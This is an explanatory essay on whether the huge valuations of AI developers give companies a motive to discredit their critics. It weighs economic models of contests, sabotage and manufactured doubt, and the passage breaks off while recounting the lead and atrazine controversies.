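# Large commercial prizes in AI and efforts to discredit the industry's critics

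## What is at stake and what counts as discrediting a critic

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the most expensive commercial ventures in history, and some of the people who know the technology best publicly argue that it is dangerous or badly governed. The prize is the very large sums that AI developers, their investors and the firms that sell them chips and computing power stand to gain if development and sales go ahead unhindered. A critic is a researcher, employee, campaign group or legislator who publicly warns about AI products or the way companies develop them. Critics can reduce the prize if they persuade lawmakers, customers or shareholders. A company can rebut a warning by answering what the critic says. It can also discredit the critic by trying to lower the audience's trust in them. People disagree about whether a large prize predictably leads to discrediting, and they disagreed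 about this before AI, when makers of leaded petrol, weedkillers and refrigerants faced critics.

### The size of the prize and who holds it

Investors' valuations of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, give the clearest measure of what is at stake.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At $83 the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that holders of options and similar rights can still claim. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly took the value above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record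 Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price then fell, and by 4 December the company was worth a little over $1.6 trillion, according to *OpenAI* (2026), an analysis on the German investor site onvista.

OpenAI has put off going public until 2027, so its valuation depends on what private investors agree to pay. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Reports differ on how much it had raised. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gave $11 billion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, citing CNBC, gave $15 billion, half of what the company had first sought. These are press reports and are not backed by any OpenAI filing.

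The revenue figures also vary in reliability. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its amended prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI's figure for the same quarter, $10 billion, comes from one unnamed person cited in a Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Multiplying these figures by four gives about $68 billion a year for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Run rates, which project a recent short period of sales over a full year, are higher. onvista puts Anthropic's at just over $80 billion and OpenAI's at $61–63 billion, but names no source for either number. Its OpenAI figure includes sales through other companies' platforms, which OpenAI does not count.

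Based on the quarterly figures, investors are paying about 22 times annual revenue for Anthropic and about 31 times for OpenAI, so most of the price depends on future sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributed Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million to short-term purchases of computing power.

Both companies have also committed to spending in expectation of those future sales. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. OpenAI's payment obligations to 2030 come to $750 billion, according to onvista, which also calculates the revenue growth that would cover them. If revenue reaches $35 billion in 2026, triples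 to $105 billion in 2027 and then grows by 40 per cent a year, it will total $746 billion from 2027 to 2030. Even this test is generous, because not all revenue is available to meet those obligations. By the same rough arithmetic, if revenue stayed at $35 billion for one year before tripling, the four-year total would fall to about $493 billion.

The money goes to suppliers, several of which are also owners. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts the total for contracts with named suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, at roughly $637 billion. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the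 offer price. The chip firms AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC, together with Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, invested another $26 billion at the listing. CNBC's David Faber reported investments in OpenAI of about $30 billion from Nvidia and $65 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. A chip maker that owns shares in its customers loses both orders and share value if AI development slows. Staff at the developers also hold shares.

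Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single share that carries no economic rights. Outside shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. The filing also shows that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

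All these are market prices and contracts. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent critic, tried to estimate the much larger value of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do the whole range of things people can do. He supposed that such AI could give everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in a rich country, which he set, somewhat arbitrarily, at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would then have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, an increase of $674 trillion a year. Economists convert an endless yearly income into a present value by dividing it by a discount rate, the rate at which they mark down future money. At a rate of 5 per cent, the extra income is worth roughly $13,500 trillion today.

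Russell offered this as a crude ballpark figure, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. A discount rate of 10 per cent halves it. If the tenfold rise came twenty years later, the present value at 5 per cent would be about $5,100 trillion. More importantly, the sum is a benefit to humanity as a whole, and developers would collect only the part they could charge for. OpenAI and Anthropic are together valued at about $2.75 trillion, or some 0.02 per cent of Russell's figure. Still, an investor who takes even a small fraction of that figure seriously has reason to think today's valuations could rise much further.

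### How a critic can threaten the money

Securities law requires a company selling shares to tell buyers what could hurt the business, and Anthropic spent 93 of the 335 pages of its October prospectus on such risks. The list shows how criticism might lead to losses, but it doesn't estimate how likely those losses are. Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

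Legislation is the most direct way for criticism to hurt AI companies financially. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its own business. Critics supply lawmakers with the incidents, the explanations and often the draft remedies. Even the prospect of legislation can move share prices. AI shares swung sharply in the weeks before Anthropic's listing, partly because of worries about the industry's debt and partly because of a possible crackdown led by Democrats after the midterm elections, as CBS News reported in an article republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

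Delay is damaging because costs continue in the meantime. Anthropic's customers pay largely for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to the prospectus as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Critics of data centres can cause delay without a national law. Anthropic told investors that increasingly organised opposition to new sites could make computing power harder to secure, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

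A company whose reputation suffers can lose customers or fail to attract new ones. The example in Anthropic's prospectus is its dispute with the US government, which designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company expects the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Buyers might hesitate in the same way if a credible researcher told them a product was unsafe. Anthropic also lists the loss of key employees among its risks. If a critic persuades a researcher to resign, the company loses scarce skills and the researcher may become a critic with inside knowledge.

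All of this can affect the share price, and at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a one per cent change is $15 billion. Most of Anthropic's earlier shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, and the founders up to 365, so they have a particular reason to care what the public thinks of the company during that time.

It is much easier to show that a critic could cost the industry money than to find a sum that a particular critic did cost it. There is also decent evidence against overstating the threat. Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, and they still paid more than the price range it had first proposed. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), noted that the record sale went ahead despite public anxiety that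 AI threatens lives and livelihoods. A later fall in the share price would not prove much either, because large falls are common. The financial firm Truist studied 32 of the largest listings and found that shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in the first year.

"The industry" also includes companies with different positions on AI's risks. Anthropic warns about AI more loudly than its rivals do. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company told investors its safety positions could bring "political backlash". A company can therefore hold a large share of the prize and still be one of the critics whom others attack.

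### Telling a rebuttal from an attack on the person

Suppose a researcher reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the company replies that she tested a version it had already withdrawn, it is rebutting her, whereas a reply that a competitor pays her doesn't address the advice. Real cases are seldom this clear, and four questions help to sort them.

1. **Does the attack address the claim or the speaker?** Talk about the speaker is sometimes relevant. Anyone can repeat a published test, so the tester's character hardly matters. A former employee who describes a private meeting asks the audience to rely on his honesty, and evidence about his honesty then bears on the claim.

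2. **Is it true?** An accurate statement that a critic takes money from a rival gives the audience something to weigh. A false one only misleads. Many attacks fall in between, for instance when someone presents a small grant from years ago as though it were the critic's livelihood.

3. **Is the payer disclosed?** Audiences discount what a company says in its own defence because they know its interest. A hidden payer escapes that discount. The usual name for paid or organised messaging that passes itself off as spontaneous public opinion is astroturfing.

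4. **Is it coordinated?** Ten people who reach the same judgement separately are better evidence than ten who work from the same memo. Similar wording and timing can suggest a memo, but they also appear when many people react to one widely read post. A shared contractor, script or plan is stronger evidence.

Whether an attack targets the person, whether it is true and whether its sponsor is disclosed are separate questions. If a spokesman says on the record, and accurately, that a critic works for a competitor, the attack is personal, but most people would call it ordinary argument. A company that secretly pays for a sound technical rebuttal fails to disclose its role but does not discredit anyone. An attack deserves the word "smear" when it makes a false or misleading charge against a person and conceals its sponsor, and coordination makes it more effective. Firings, restrictive contracts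 and legal demands are related tactics. They can silence critics without harming their reputations, and they count as discrediting only when they also lower the audience's trust in those critics.

### Grades of evidence for a commercial motive

None of the four answers settles why someone attacked a critic. For that, the evidence comes in three grades.

The strongest evidence is a contract, invoice, internal message, court record or official spending report showing that a party with money at stake paid for the attack or ordered it. Even then, the person who took the money may have believed everything they said, and it may be true.

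The next level down is a documented link, where the attacker works for such a party, invests in it or receives its grants, but no record ties the money to this particular attack. A link justifies further questions, but it does not show that the attacker acted on anyone's behalf, because people also tend to join and fund organisations they already agree with.

The weakest grade is alignment of interest, where the attacker or somebody else would gain if the critic lost credibility, and nothing more is known. The sums described above give so many people an interest that this grade is almost no help in telling one person from another. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100, a leading share index, after fifteen trading days. From then on, anyone with savings in a fund that tracks the index would gain a little when Anthropic's shares rose. Many people attack critics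 of AI because they think the critics are wrong, dislike their politics, or dislike them personally.

The record is biased because internal documents mostly come out through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries, often years after the event. A recent case may therefore have a low grade either because there was no hidden payment or because nobody has yet had the power to look for one.

### Effective altruism and the word "doomer"

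Attacks on AI's critics constantly mention effective altruism (EA), a loosely defined movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. An AFP article in The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not lessen the duty to help a stranger. The movement took shape from 2007, when two former finance workers founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, including AI, and its donors pay for much of the research on AI safety. It has personal ties to Anthropic through GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, although her brother Dario, the chief executive, says he is not part of the movement. Supporters regard EA as a rational way to do good,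 while many in the Trump administration think it feeds exaggerated fears about AI.

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think that AI could cause a catastrophe. It can refer to someone who puts the chance at one in ten and wants more testing before release, or to someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain and wants development to stop. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei himself puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

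## Why a large prize might pay for attacks on critics, and why it might not

### A calculation for one firm

Consider a firm that faces one proposed rule. If lawmakers adopt the rule, the firm loses L dollars. They adopt it with probability q, so the firm's expected loss is q × L. A critic supports the rule, and the more lawmakers trust the critic, the higher q is. Money spent on damaging that trust therefore lowers q, and the firm gains by spending more until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. An attack can also backfire, so the expected cost of a backlash belongs in the sum. Write a for the amount spent on the attack and B for the expected backlash. The firm then minimises

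q(a) × L + a + B(a)

and stops where −q′(a) × L = 1 + B′(a). The left-hand side is the expected loss that one more dollar avoids. The right-hand side is that dollar plus the extra backlash it brings.

A firm worth $1 trillion, somewhat less than investors pay for OpenAI or Anthropic, would lose $10 billion from a rule that cost it 1 per cent of its value. Lowering q by one percentage point would be worth $100 million to the firm, so a public relations contractor who charges $5 million would have to lower q by only a twentieth of a percentage point to earn back the fee. The simplest argument for expecting attacks, a good but limited one, is that the price of a campaign hardly matters at these stakes.

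The backlash matters much more. Suppose a journalist has a one-in-ten chance of tracing the campaign to the firm, and exposure would leave q five points higher than if the firm had done nothing. The expected cost of exposure is then $50 million. To break even, the campaign has to lower q by about 0.6 points when it stays hidden, twelve times as much as before. A larger prize barely reduces that figure, because L multiplies the damage from exposure as well as the gain from success. If the rule would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the campaign would still have to lower q by about 0.56 points.

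Lowering q by a point is worth $100 million to the firm whether it does so by attacking the critic, lobbying, publishing an honest rebuttal or fixing the fault that the critic complained about. Fixing the fault can also reduce L, since a firm that already meets the rule's requirements loses little when the rule arrives. A sensible firm uses the cheapest method first. If a point costs $2 million by rebuttal and $8 million by attack, the firm will turn to attack only once a further point by rebuttal also costs $8 million.

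So a large L predicts heavy spending on influence of some kind, but not attacks in particular. To predict attacks, we also need a reason to think they would be cheaper than the alternatives. An attack might be cheaper if the critic is right, because a rebuttal would then fail. It might also be cheaper if the claim rests on the critic's word about private events, or if lawmakers cannot follow the technical argument and go by reputation instead.

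### When the critic fights back

The calculation so far assumes that the critic does not respond to attacks. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model in which both sides spend money to win a prize, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The losing side does not get its money back. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves this contest for any number of players. The solution reduces to a short formula when two sides compete and a dollar is equally effective for both.

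Let V₁ be what winning is worth to side 1 and x₁ what it spends, and likewise for side 2. Side 1 maximises V₁ × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², so it stops spending where V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Side 2 stops where V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, which means that the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Putting that back into side 1's condition gives

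x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

and side 1 wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂). The critic's stake in this formula is whatever the critic would give up in order to win, and it need not be money that the critic would receive.

| Firm's stake | Critic's stake | Firm spends | Critic spends | Firm wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $25 million | $25 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $83 million | $8.3 million | 91% |
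| $10 billion | $100 million | $98 million | $1.0 million | 99.0% |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $99 million | $0.5 million | 99.5% |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $192 million | $3.8 million | 98% |

Doubling the firm's stake from $10 billion to $20 billion raises its spending by about $1 million, while doubling the critic's stake nearly doubles the firm's spending. The firm never spends more than the critic's stake, however large its own stake becomes. A larger prize matters while the two stakes are roughly equal, as the top two rows show, but the effect fades once the firm's stake is much larger than the critic's.

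This is consistent with the earlier calculation. A larger L still makes each percentage point off q more valuable, but a firm that already wins 99 times in 100 can lower q by at most one more point, and the next dollar it spends lowers q by very little.

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found the same pattern in a more general contest in which doubling one's spending need not double one's weight in the raffle. Raising the underdog's stake makes both sides spend more, whereas raising the favourite's stake makes the favourite spend more and the underdog less. In AI, a jump in valuations should therefore discourage critics slightly and change the companies' behaviour little. A critic who gains donors, a bill or a large audience should provoke a much bigger response.

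*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) separates a contestant's motivation, meaning how much it values the prize, from its strength, meaning how much its effort improves its chances. A respected scientist may get more attention from one newspaper article than a company gets from a month of advertising. If the critic in the third row of the table could achieve the same effect as the firm at a tenth of the cost, the critic would count as having a stake of $1 billion, and the firm would spend about $826 million instead of $98 million. If the critic were stronger still, the firm's spending would rise to a peak of $2.5 billion when the two sides were evenly matched, then fall as the critic became the favourite. Critics have beaten industries far more often than one time in a hundred, as they eventually did over leaded petrol, so equal strength per dollar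 is probably the least realistic assumption in the table.

The bigger limitation is that x combines every kind of effort, including lobbying, rebuttal and attacks. If the mix stays the same, attacks grow when critics gain strength. But if a stronger critic also has better evidence, or the public would resent seeing that critic attacked, the firm may lobby more and leave the critic alone.

### Making the rival do worse

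One economic model of pay distinguishes between working harder and making colleagues perform worse. When a firm promotes whoever performs best, an employee can get ahead either way, and a wider gap between the winner's pay and the loser's makes both more attractive. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that narrowing that gap reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm.

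Sabotage is hard to study in real workplaces because people hide it. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, therefore studied it in a laboratory with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. Each group of four had one employer and three workers, and played 30 rounds. In every round the employer chose a total wage bill of 300 or 600 units and a gap of zero to 192 units between the winner's and the losers' pay. Each worker then chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Both cost the worker money, and sabotage cost more. Output also depended partly on chance, and the worker with the highest output won.

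In theory, self-interested workers should add 0.083 units of sabotage for each extra unit of pay gap. The students added 0.041, about half as much. Doubling the total wage bill raised effort by about nine units and had no significant effect on sabotage. For an AI company, total value resembles the wage bill, and the difference between its value with a rule and without it resembles the pay gap. Even an enormous company therefore has no reason to sabotage the people who propose a rule that would cost it nothing.

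Two other results suggest that financial incentives don't fully explain sabotage. Students who received equal pay whatever they did still chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage out of a possible 50, at a cost to themselves and with no prize to win. Some people evidently harm others without a commercial motive. Wording also made a difference. The average across all pay schemes was 9.5 units when neutral instructions called the two choices "numbers A and B", but 7.1 when Harbring and Irlenbusch described the players as an employer and employees and called the harmful choice "sabotage". They changed the whole description at once, so the word "sabotage" alone may not explain the drop.

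The students took part anonymously, earned about €19 each for two hours, and were competing for the same prize. A critic of an AI company usually isn't competing for its revenue. The experiment supports the general idea that people do more damage to rivals when more depends on winning, but it doesn't show how much damage a chief executive with a reputation to lose would do.

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, extended the idea from offices to lobbying and concluded that sabotage there is a "small number" phenomenon, because damaging one rival helps all the others. If ten equally strong groups compete for one subsidy and one discredits another, the attacker pays the whole cost but gets only about a ninth of the benefit. With only two groups, the attacker gets all of it.

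The benefit to a firm of attacking critics depends on how many firms and how many critics there are. A firm that would bear most of the cost of a rule gets most of the benefit of an attack, whereas one of twenty equal firms gets a twentieth. It is also easier to damage a case that depends on one famous researcher than a case that fifty researchers can make equally well. This last point stretches Konrad's argument, since critics who agree with each other are not rivals for a prize. But it follows from the earlier calculation, because discrediting one of fifty interchangeable people hardly changes q.

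### Manufactured doubt and when it stops

A firm can also try to change what the public believes about its product. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models an industry whose pollution may or may not be harmful. Scientists run experiments to estimate the probability that it is. The government is "populist", meaning that it chooses the best regulation according to what citizens believe, even if scientists know better. The industry can pay for evidence that its activity is harmless, which citizens mistake for independent science.

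If the industry produces m units of such evidence, citizens' belief in harm falls from p to

p / (p + (1 − p)γᵐ)

where γ is greater than 1 and measures how reliable people take a single experiment to be. The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds: every unit of industry evidence divides the odds of harm by γ. If experiments are right two times in three, γ is 2. When scientists are 80 per cent sure of harm, the odds are 4 to 1. Three units of industry evidence reduce them to 1 to 2, so citizens put the chance of harm at one in three.

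If the evidence is cheap enough to be worth producing, the industry's best policy depends on how sure scientists are of harm. While they think harm is unlikely, the public has little to worry about and the industry spends nothing. Above a first threshold, the industry spends just enough to hold public belief at a target level, so its spending rises as scientists become more certain. At a second threshold, its spending drops abruptly to zero. In Bramoullé and Orset's worked example, the thresholds are 30 and 97 per cent. Between them, the public still believes that the chance of harm is 30 per cent, and when the industry stops spending, public belief jumps to 97 per cent.

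The sudden stop occurs because the same evidence shifts strong beliefs less. With γ at 2, one unit of industry evidence moves somebody who is 50 per cent sure down to 33 per cent, but it moves somebody who is 97 per cent sure only to about 94. An industry facing a near-consensus would have to pay for several units that barely change people's beliefs before further units had much effect, and at some point the total costs more than it saves.

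Bramoullé and Orset suspect that when the industry stops trying to influence the public, it sharply increases its political lobbying. They also expect that an opposing environmental lobby would make the industry spend more and perhaps give up earlier. Both are informed guesses, since the model includes neither effect. The thresholds depend on costs and damages, so the worked example does not show where the AI industry stands.

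Their model covers evidence about a product, not a critic's character, but attacking the scientists who report harm may be another way to get the public to discount their findings. The model also depends on citizens not noticing who paid, so it probably overstates how much deception a firm would choose if it risked exposure.

In *Merchants of doubt*, Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020) model corporate political action when a campaign group's credibility is uncertain. One tactic they analyse is creating an opposition think tank, which works as a possible radical on the other side rather than as a credible moderate. They find that this tactic cannot always match the theoretical benchmark, in which a persuader commits in advance to how it will reveal information.

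### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a rule would cost five AI developers $2 billion each and would be worth $200 a year to each of 100 million households. In a single year the households would gain $20 billion, twice what the developers together would lose. But each developer has enough at stake to justify hiring a team of lobbyists, while a household has little reason to spend even an afternoon reading the bill. Hillman and Riley reached a similar result with a formal model in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989). Contenders who value the prize less tend to stay out, which helps explain why few parties lobby actively and why they spend little relative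 to what is at stake.

Taken alone, Olson's argument suggests that industries have little reason to attack their critics, though people often cite it for the opposite conclusion. If the public never organises, the developers win cheaply and have nobody to discredit. A critic becomes worth attacking when he or she can overcome the problem Olson described, by giving millions of people a reason to care without having to spend time or money. One researcher on television can do this, and the developers may find it much cheaper to damage that researcher's reputation than to fight 100 million angry households afterwards.

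### Attacks by people who mean them

Individuals have much less to gain. The rule would cost an employee with $5 million of shares in the $1 trillion company 1 per cent of that, or $50,000, so each percentage point off q is worth $500 to her. If she writes a hostile post about the critic and it lowers q by a thousandth of a point, she gains 50 cents. An investor with $1 billion of shares would gain $100 from the same reduction. Plenty of people with shares in AI companies post hostile things about critics, but financial calculation explains very little of this behaviour.

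A better explanation is self-serving bias, the tendency to favour conclusions that benefit oneself even while judging honestly, as far as one can tell. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants identical documents from a lawsuit about a road accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle. When participants knew their roles before reading, plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was much smaller and 6 per cent failed. Participants had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, so the bias seems to have entered while they were reading.

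Somebody who has spent years building an AI system, and whose savings depend on it, is in much the same position as those plaintiffs when he reads a critic's report. He may sincerely conclude that the critic is ignorant or has a hidden agenda, without anyone paying or instructing him to say so. The wording effect in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment may also apply here, since a person who thinks he is exposing a fraud will feel less restraint than one who thinks he is sabotaging a colleague.

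The commercial explanation is harder to test if financial interest can work through sincere belief, because the absence of a payment doesn't rule it out and a determined accuser could explain any attack that way. A useful test would compare people who know equally much about AI, some of whom own shares in AI companies and some of whom don't. If the shareholders are no more hostile to critics than the others, self-serving bias has little effect. If they are more hostile, the reason could still be that people who trust AI are more likely to invest in it. The bias also affects everyone with something to lose, including critics whose salaries or standing depend on AI being dangerous.

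### What holds companies back

The restraint that follows most directly from the models is free-riding. Suppose a rule would cost the whole industry $10 billion, and a $5 million attack would lower the rule's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. The attack's expected saving to the industry is $10 million. A firm that would bear 60 per cent of the rule's cost saves $6 million and will pay for the attack, but a firm that would bear 20 per cent saves $2 million and will wait for another firm to pay. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* (1990) shows formally that when everyone on a side shares the prize, total spending is less than the average stake of a single contender. Five firms with $2 billion each at stake would therefore spend less than $2 billion in total, although together they stand to lose $10 billion.

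Firms can get around this by pooling their money in a trade association or a political fund. Shared owners also reduce the problem. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it benefits from an attack on a critic who threatens either company.

Losing staff can hurt a developer more than paying a contractor's fee. Developers compete for a limited number of researchers, some of whom share the critics' worries or used to work with them. An attack on a former colleague could prompt senior researchers to resign. Harbring and Irlenbusch also found that sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 4.4 when players could send each other messages, although the effect disappeared in the last round, when players no longer had to go on working together. AI researchers who expect to meet again at conferences, or to apply for jobs at each other's companies, have a similar reason for restraint, though it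 is weaker for those about to cash out and leave.

A critic can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact, and the suit may let the critic's lawyers demand internal messages. A cautious company will therefore avoid written orders and specific accusations, and may prefer insinuation and opinion, which US law protects more strongly. The threat of a suit probably prevents some attacks, but it also makes the rest harder to document. A company can also use the courts against a critic. A legal demand that costs a large firm almost nothing can take up months of a small nonprofit's time.

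Finally, firms may have less reason to attack critics because they may want different rules. Suppose a law requires $50 million of safety testing a year. A developer with $40 billion of revenue could easily afford this, while a start-up with $100 million would lose half its revenue. The large developer might welcome the law, and might benefit if the critic who proposed it became more credible. Such support can be sincere, or it can be an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes the rules for its own benefit. In either case, the combined value of all AI companies overstates the motive for attacking one critic, because it includes firms that support what the critic proposes.

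### Predictions for the cases

1. Attacks increase when a critic is close to changing a decision, for example shortly before a vote, and not simply when company valuations rise.

2. Firms direct personal attacks at critics who are prominent, few in number and hard to rebut. When a critic has made a mistake that anyone can check, firms point out the mistake.

3. Lobbying and political spending are much larger than spending on attacks, and some firms with a great deal at stake do not attack anyone.

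4. Where someone does pay for an attack, the payer is a dominant firm, an investor with shares in several firms or a pooled fund. Small firms leave it to others.

5. Many attacks come from people who have a financial interest but received no payment or instruction, and people with such an interest are more hostile than equally informed people without one.

6. Firms that would gain from a rule stay out of attacks on its supporters or take the supporters' side.

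7. When the evidence of harm becomes overwhelming, the industry stops disputing it quite suddenly and lobbies over the terms of regulation instead.

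## Earlier industries: lead, weedkiller and refrigerants

In *The Case of Deborah Rice*, Needleman (2008) predicts that a researcher who finds that a compound worth billions of dollars endangers the public will "almost certainly" end up in a fight that has little to do with scientific truth. The essay is about a toxicologist whom the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed as chair of a panel reviewing a fire retardant, but Needleman had been through a fight of his own over lead. His prediction is stronger than those of the economic models, in which a firm has several other ways to protect its profits. The histories of lead and the weedkiller atrazine match his prediction fairly well, while DuPont's history with refrigerants matches it only for about the first ten years.

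### Lead in children's teeth

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. By the 1970s nobody disputed that a large dose of lead could poison a child, and the argument was about doses too small to cause obvious illness. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reported on airborne lead in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that a number of the report's panel members, consultants and contributors had ties to the oil and lead-additive industries or had received their support. The EPA chose not to rely on the report, but the lead industry used it in public relations to argue that leaded petrol did not endanger health.

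Blood tests mainly reflect recent exposure, so Needleman looked at milk teeth, which store lead over several years. He and his colleagues collected them from schoolchildren in Chelsea and Somerville, near Boston, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. They gave a battery of tests to 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group averaged about 102 on an IQ test and the low-lead group about 106.5. The team examined 39 other variables and concluded that none explained the gap. Teachers who did not know the lead levels also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often the teacher reported problems such as distractibility.

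A 4.5-point gap in IQ would be hard to notice in one child but would matter a good deal across a population. If average IQ fell from 100 to 95.5 and the spread stayed the same, the share of people scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent.

Some of the early criticism was ordinary scientific disagreement. Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who also studied lead and had received research money from a lead-industry association, argued that Needleman had not allowed properly for differences between families. In 1983 an EPA panel decided that neither his study nor hers could settle the matter. Needleman reanalysed his data, and the agency later accepted his conclusion.

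The dispute became personal after a lawsuit in which the US government wanted several companies to pay for cleaning up lead waste in Midvale, Utah. Needleman was due to testify for the government in 1990. The companies' side hired Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, as expert witnesses, and the two spent two days in Needleman's laboratory going through his data. The parties settled before trial. In 1991 Ernhart and Scarr took their criticisms to the federal office that handled research misconduct, alleging that Needleman had selected children and analyses in ways that produced his result.

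A preliminary inquiry by the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, found no evidence of fraud, falsification or plagiarism but did not rule out misconduct. A hearing board then took evidence in public in 1992 and unanimously cleared him of misconduct. Federal officials agreed, but asked him to correct errors in the 1979 paper, and the journal printed his correction in 1994.

Ernhart and Scarr had worked for companies that stood to pay for lead pollution. That link is documented, but it does not show that a company ordered the complaint. The complaint is also hard to classify as either a rebuttal or an attack on Needleman. How he chose the children bears directly on his result, and the paper did contain errors. But a scientist who thinks a colleague chose his data badly can publish a reanalysis. An accusation of misconduct puts the colleague's career at risk, and Needleman spent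 years answering the one against him.

Other evidence supported his findings. When he traced 132 of the children eleven years later, those with high lead levels had about seven times the odds of dropping out of high school. In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues published a pooled analysis of seven studies covering 1,333 children. They estimated a loss of 6.9 IQ points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre.

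### Tyrone Hayes and Syngenta's files

Atrazine is a weedkiller that American farmers spray mainly on maize. Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, first studied its effects on frogs for a panel paid by the manufacturer, now part of the Swiss company Syngenta. He left in 2000 after a dispute over his results. Two years later he and his colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that as little as 0.1 parts per billion of atrazine in the water caused abnormal sex organs in up to a fifth of African clawed frogs. The US limit for drinking water is 3 parts per billion.

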